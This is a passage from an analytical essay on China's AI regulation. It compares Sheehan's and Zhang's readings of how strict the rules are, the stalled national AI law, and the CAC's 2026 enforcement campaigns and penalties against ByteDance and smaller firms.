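Sheehan acknowledges that the duty to spread "positive energy" is too vague to enforce, and that the rules protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state. China's plan for digital IDs is an example of the second limit. In the 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, he and Singer explain that the IDs will let companies see less of their users' information and give the government more of it.

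Delivery riders have the same problem. The recommendation algorithm rules require platforms to protect them, but Sheehan acknowledges that riders still work in gruelling conditions and that the authorities have detained strike leaders. Riders may benefit if officials choose to enforce the rules, but can't safely organize to demand enforcement.

Other duties disappeared before they took effect. The demand for accurate training data was not the only thing that the CAC softened in the April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures. Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, lists what else changed:

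- Providers have to take appropriate measures to make outputs accurate, but they no longer have to guarantee it.
- The CAC dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content.
- When users break the rules, providers can warn them or limit some functions instead of cutting them off.
- The measures cover only services offered to the public.

The last change frees the most activity from the rules. It exempts AI that companies sell to other businesses or use internally, as well as research. Zhang worries that this leaves many industrial uses of AI largely unregulated.

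### The missing AI law

All the rules discussed so far are ministry regulations. A national law would carry more weight, because more powerful bodies have to agree to it and the courts and many agencies then apply it. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan for 2023, and scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model draft that August. Sheehan thought an official draft might follow within about a year. In early 2024, Zhang thought drafting and public consultation could still be years away, and her estimate was more accurate.

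China still has no comprehensive AI law. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, promised to speed up work on one, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November, the day after another commission press conference, that work on the law would accelerate. The national legislature's standing committee was meeting that week, and its agenda, which appears in Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026), included bills on Antarctica, water, finance and state-owned assets, but none on AI.

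### Does control depend on the political mood?

Sheehan and Singer link the postponement to a wider cycle. They argue that Chinese leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel vulnerable. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How leaders saw China's AI | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Minimal, alongside heavy investment |
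| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in key areas, such as facial recognition | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | The first two regulations, and a crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softer generative AI measures; AI law postponed |
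| Since early 2025 | Competitive again, after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak; venture funding for AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year | New labelling regulation; reported travel limits on some DeepSeek staff |

They write that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but their own figures don't quite fit this. In the first period, the economy grew steadily while leaders thought China was behind in AI, and regulation stayed light. Confidence therefore looks like the better predictor of regulation, although three completed periods are very few to judge by.

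The force of a rule may vary with the political mood, but some duties survived the most permissive period. After ChatGPT's release, officials kept both earlier regulations and created the large-model filing, the most demanding procedure of all. They dropped requirements that companies couldn't meet and kept the tests for forbidden content. So the content rules seem to bind companies in both strict and lenient periods.

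Enforcement of the vaguer duties depends much more on the political mood. Officials can ignore the "positive energy" clause for years and still use it when the leadership wants a crackdown. Companies know this and may behave cautiously even when nobody is enforcing it.

### Toutiao and the power behind the rules

The CAC punished ByteDance's news app Toutiao in 2017 and again in April 2018, well before it had any regulation on algorithms. In the 2018 case, Toutiao and three other news apps disappeared from app stores. ByteDance attributed the offending videos to algorithms that selected videos based on users' preferences and the videos' popularity, not their quality or truth. According to Zhang, the authorities made the company add human oversight to keep its content in line with socialist values.

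ByteDance was already under orders to put people in charge of its algorithms, so the later clause on manual intervention in lists of trending topics may have changed little there. It could have mattered more to platforms the CAC had never punished.

By February 2023, two months before the CAC published its draft on generative AI, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Around the start of August, two weeks before the final measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. The timing suggests that the new measures prompted the orders to Apple, but the earlier orders to Tencent and Ant Group show that officials could have acted without a specific rule.

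The CAC clearly doesn't get its power over companies from these rules. But the rules let companies find out in advance what the CAC wants and give officials across the country the same list of demands.

### Zhang's case for strategic leniency

This signalling is central to Zhang's argument. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that laws influence people not only by threatening punishment but also by showing what those in power want and helping people coordinate. Zhang thinks this matters especially in China, where officials and judges answer to superiors and watch closely for changes in policy. Chinese lawyers say that the law decides small cases and politics decides big ones.

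In her view, the softening of the generative AI draft was a signal to investors. Because seven government bodies signed the final text, investors could reasonably conclude that supporters of growth had won the argument inside the government. They needed the reassurance because the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 had reduced the value of China's technology companies by more than $1 trillion.

Zhang thinks the public gained little. The measures mostly repeat existing law and leave the difficult questions open. For example, they forbid companies to infringe intellectual property when training models but don't define infringement.

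She also found little sign of strict enforcement. When she wrote, in early 2024, the authorities had not used any of the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company liable for an infringement. By 31 August 2023, two weeks after the generative AI measures took effect, eleven companies had received approval to launch their services. The courts also helped the industry. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in a picture someone had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the presiding judge said this would encourage people to use AI for creative work.

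Zhang gives several reasons for this leniency. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. The economy was weak, and American export controls had made officials more anxious about falling behind. AI's harms had not yet become a threat to political stability. But she thinks leniency is risky because the Chinese government tends to respond to new dangers only once they are hard to reverse.

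Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. The August 2023 approvals don't show how long those companies had already been dealing with officials, who had published their draft in April. The courts' record has also become more mixed. Merits & Tree's June 2026 digest lists a case in which the Guangzhou Internet Court denied copyright protection to an AI illustration because there was too little proof of how its maker had created it. The decision is compatible with the Beijing ruling, which rested on the user's creative choices, but it makes copyright harder to obtain.

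Courts have also begun to hold AI companies responsible for what their products do. The firm's January 2026 digest lists China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination" and an appeal hearing in the first case in which an AI provider received a criminal sentence, over pornographic content. The criminal case is consistent with Zhang's argument that Beijing goes easy on the industry, because she has always made an exception for content, which she thinks Beijing controls strictly.

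### Did China catch up under heavy rules or light ones?

Sheehan argues that China caught up under burdensome regulations, which seems to conflict with Zhang's view that a relaxed approach could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Zhang made that prediction about a year before DeepSeek released R1.

Sheehan and Zhang are partly measuring different things. Sheehan looks mainly at what a company must do before it releases a model. On that measure China is much stricter than the United States, since the government testing in Trump's order is voluntary. Zhang looks at everything that might cost a company money, including the European Union's AI Act, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and the copyright, privacy and defamation suits that American companies face. A Chinese chatbot could have more trouble than an American one reaching the market but less trouble afterwards.

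Sheehan's own work partly supports Zhang. China did much of its catching up between late 2022 and early 2025, and he and Singer describe Beijing in those years as willing to give up some control to close the gap. But they also call the technical standards from that period "highly burdensome", even after the softening.

Neither of them thinks regulation decided the outcome. Sheehan gives more weight to capital, talent and computing power, noting that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country and that companies like Alibaba can build on a large scale. He credits the narrow, flexible design of the rules only with helping innovation continue. He also attributes the American recovery over the year to June 2026 to access to capital and computing power.

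To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to know how heavily the rules burden companies. They could ask companies how many months finished models waited for approval, and how much staff time and computing power went into passing the tests. They could also compare public chatbots with AI products sold to businesses, which the measures exempt. If the burden were heavy, the exempt products should have reached customers noticeably faster. The comparison would be rough, because a company may build both kinds of product on the same model.

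Evidence for Zhang's reading would show Chinese companies gaining from practices that their foreign competitors couldn't adopt as cheaply, such as training on copyrighted work without paying for it. Her argument also implies that Chinese companies should lose ground when Beijing tightens its control. American companies did pull ahead again after Chinese policy began to tighten in 2025, but their greater computing power explains this at least as well.

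### What officials punished in 2026

Chinese regulators often enforce rules through campaigns, in which offices across the country concentrate on one problem for several months. The CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026. 王's *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) gives the results of the first phase, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives those of the second. Both are state media reports of the CAC's own figures.

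| | First phase, announced 6 July | Second phase, announced 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts punished | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Products | More than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents | More than 2,400 websites and apps |

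The 14,000 products had broken various rules, so the figure doesn't show how many were removed for failing to file. It may also overstate the campaign's reach. If it includes the more than 14,000 AI agents already removed from platforms in Shanghai, most of the products counted could be individual chatbot characters.

During the first phase, Huawei began checking whether generative AI services in its app store had completed their filing and labelled their content. This change is less dramatic but may matter more, because an unregistered app now risks losing its distribution even if no official looks at it.

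The second phase of the campaign mostly targeted content posted by users. The CAC's notice, reprinted in National Business Daily's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes seven types of violation. Six involve social media accounts, such as those that used AI to fake disaster scenes or to put lurid new plots into classic novels. Only one involves AI products, and it covers sexual content and other material harmful to minors. Much of the campaign is therefore stronger evidence of how strictly China polices what people post than of AI companies' compliance with the rules written for them.

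The labelling rules have led to more action against companies. In February 2026 the CAC completed several investigations of platforms that had carried unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. In late April regulators punished three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI (named in DoNews' *即梦AI*). Regulators summoned the operators, warned them, ordered them to fix the problem and penalized the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). This was much milder than Toutiao's three-week removal from the app stores, although the party also considers a missing label less serious than forbidden content.

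Smaller companies have sometimes fared worse. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) discusses cases that the CAC published on 15 September. A company in Sichuan ran a small chatbot and image generator inside WeChat. It had left out both visible and hidden labels and had never completed a security assessment. The regulator took the service offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that gave users access to other companies' models, also without an assessment. The regulator warned the company and ordered it to correct the problem.

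The three cases fit a scale of penalties that rises with the number of violations about as well as they fit favouritism towards large companies like ByteDance. The small company in Sichuan had broken two sets of rules, while officials punished ByteDance's products only over labels. The Jiangsu company was also small, and it kept its websites.

Enforcement of the duties on pricing and labour is harder to assess. The CAC's September campaign notice lists no violations of the ban on unreasonable price discrimination or of the protections for delivery riders. But the campaign had other targets, and the market regulator, which co-signed the recommendation algorithm rules, can act separately. It published five cases of unfair competition in AI in February, according to Merits & Tree's digest for that month. The CAC notice doesn't mention the companion rules either, but they had been in force for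 only seven weeks.

In the cases of 15 September, regulators fined a Chongqing property company for secretly using facial recognition on customers and a Shanghai company for sending personal data abroad, but they fined neither of the AI companies in HexCode's account. The two fined companies had violated the Personal Information Protection Law, a national statute, whereas the AI companies had violated ministerial regulations. If that explains the difference, the postponement of the AI law has left officials with weaker financial penalties for AI companies, though they can still take a product offline.
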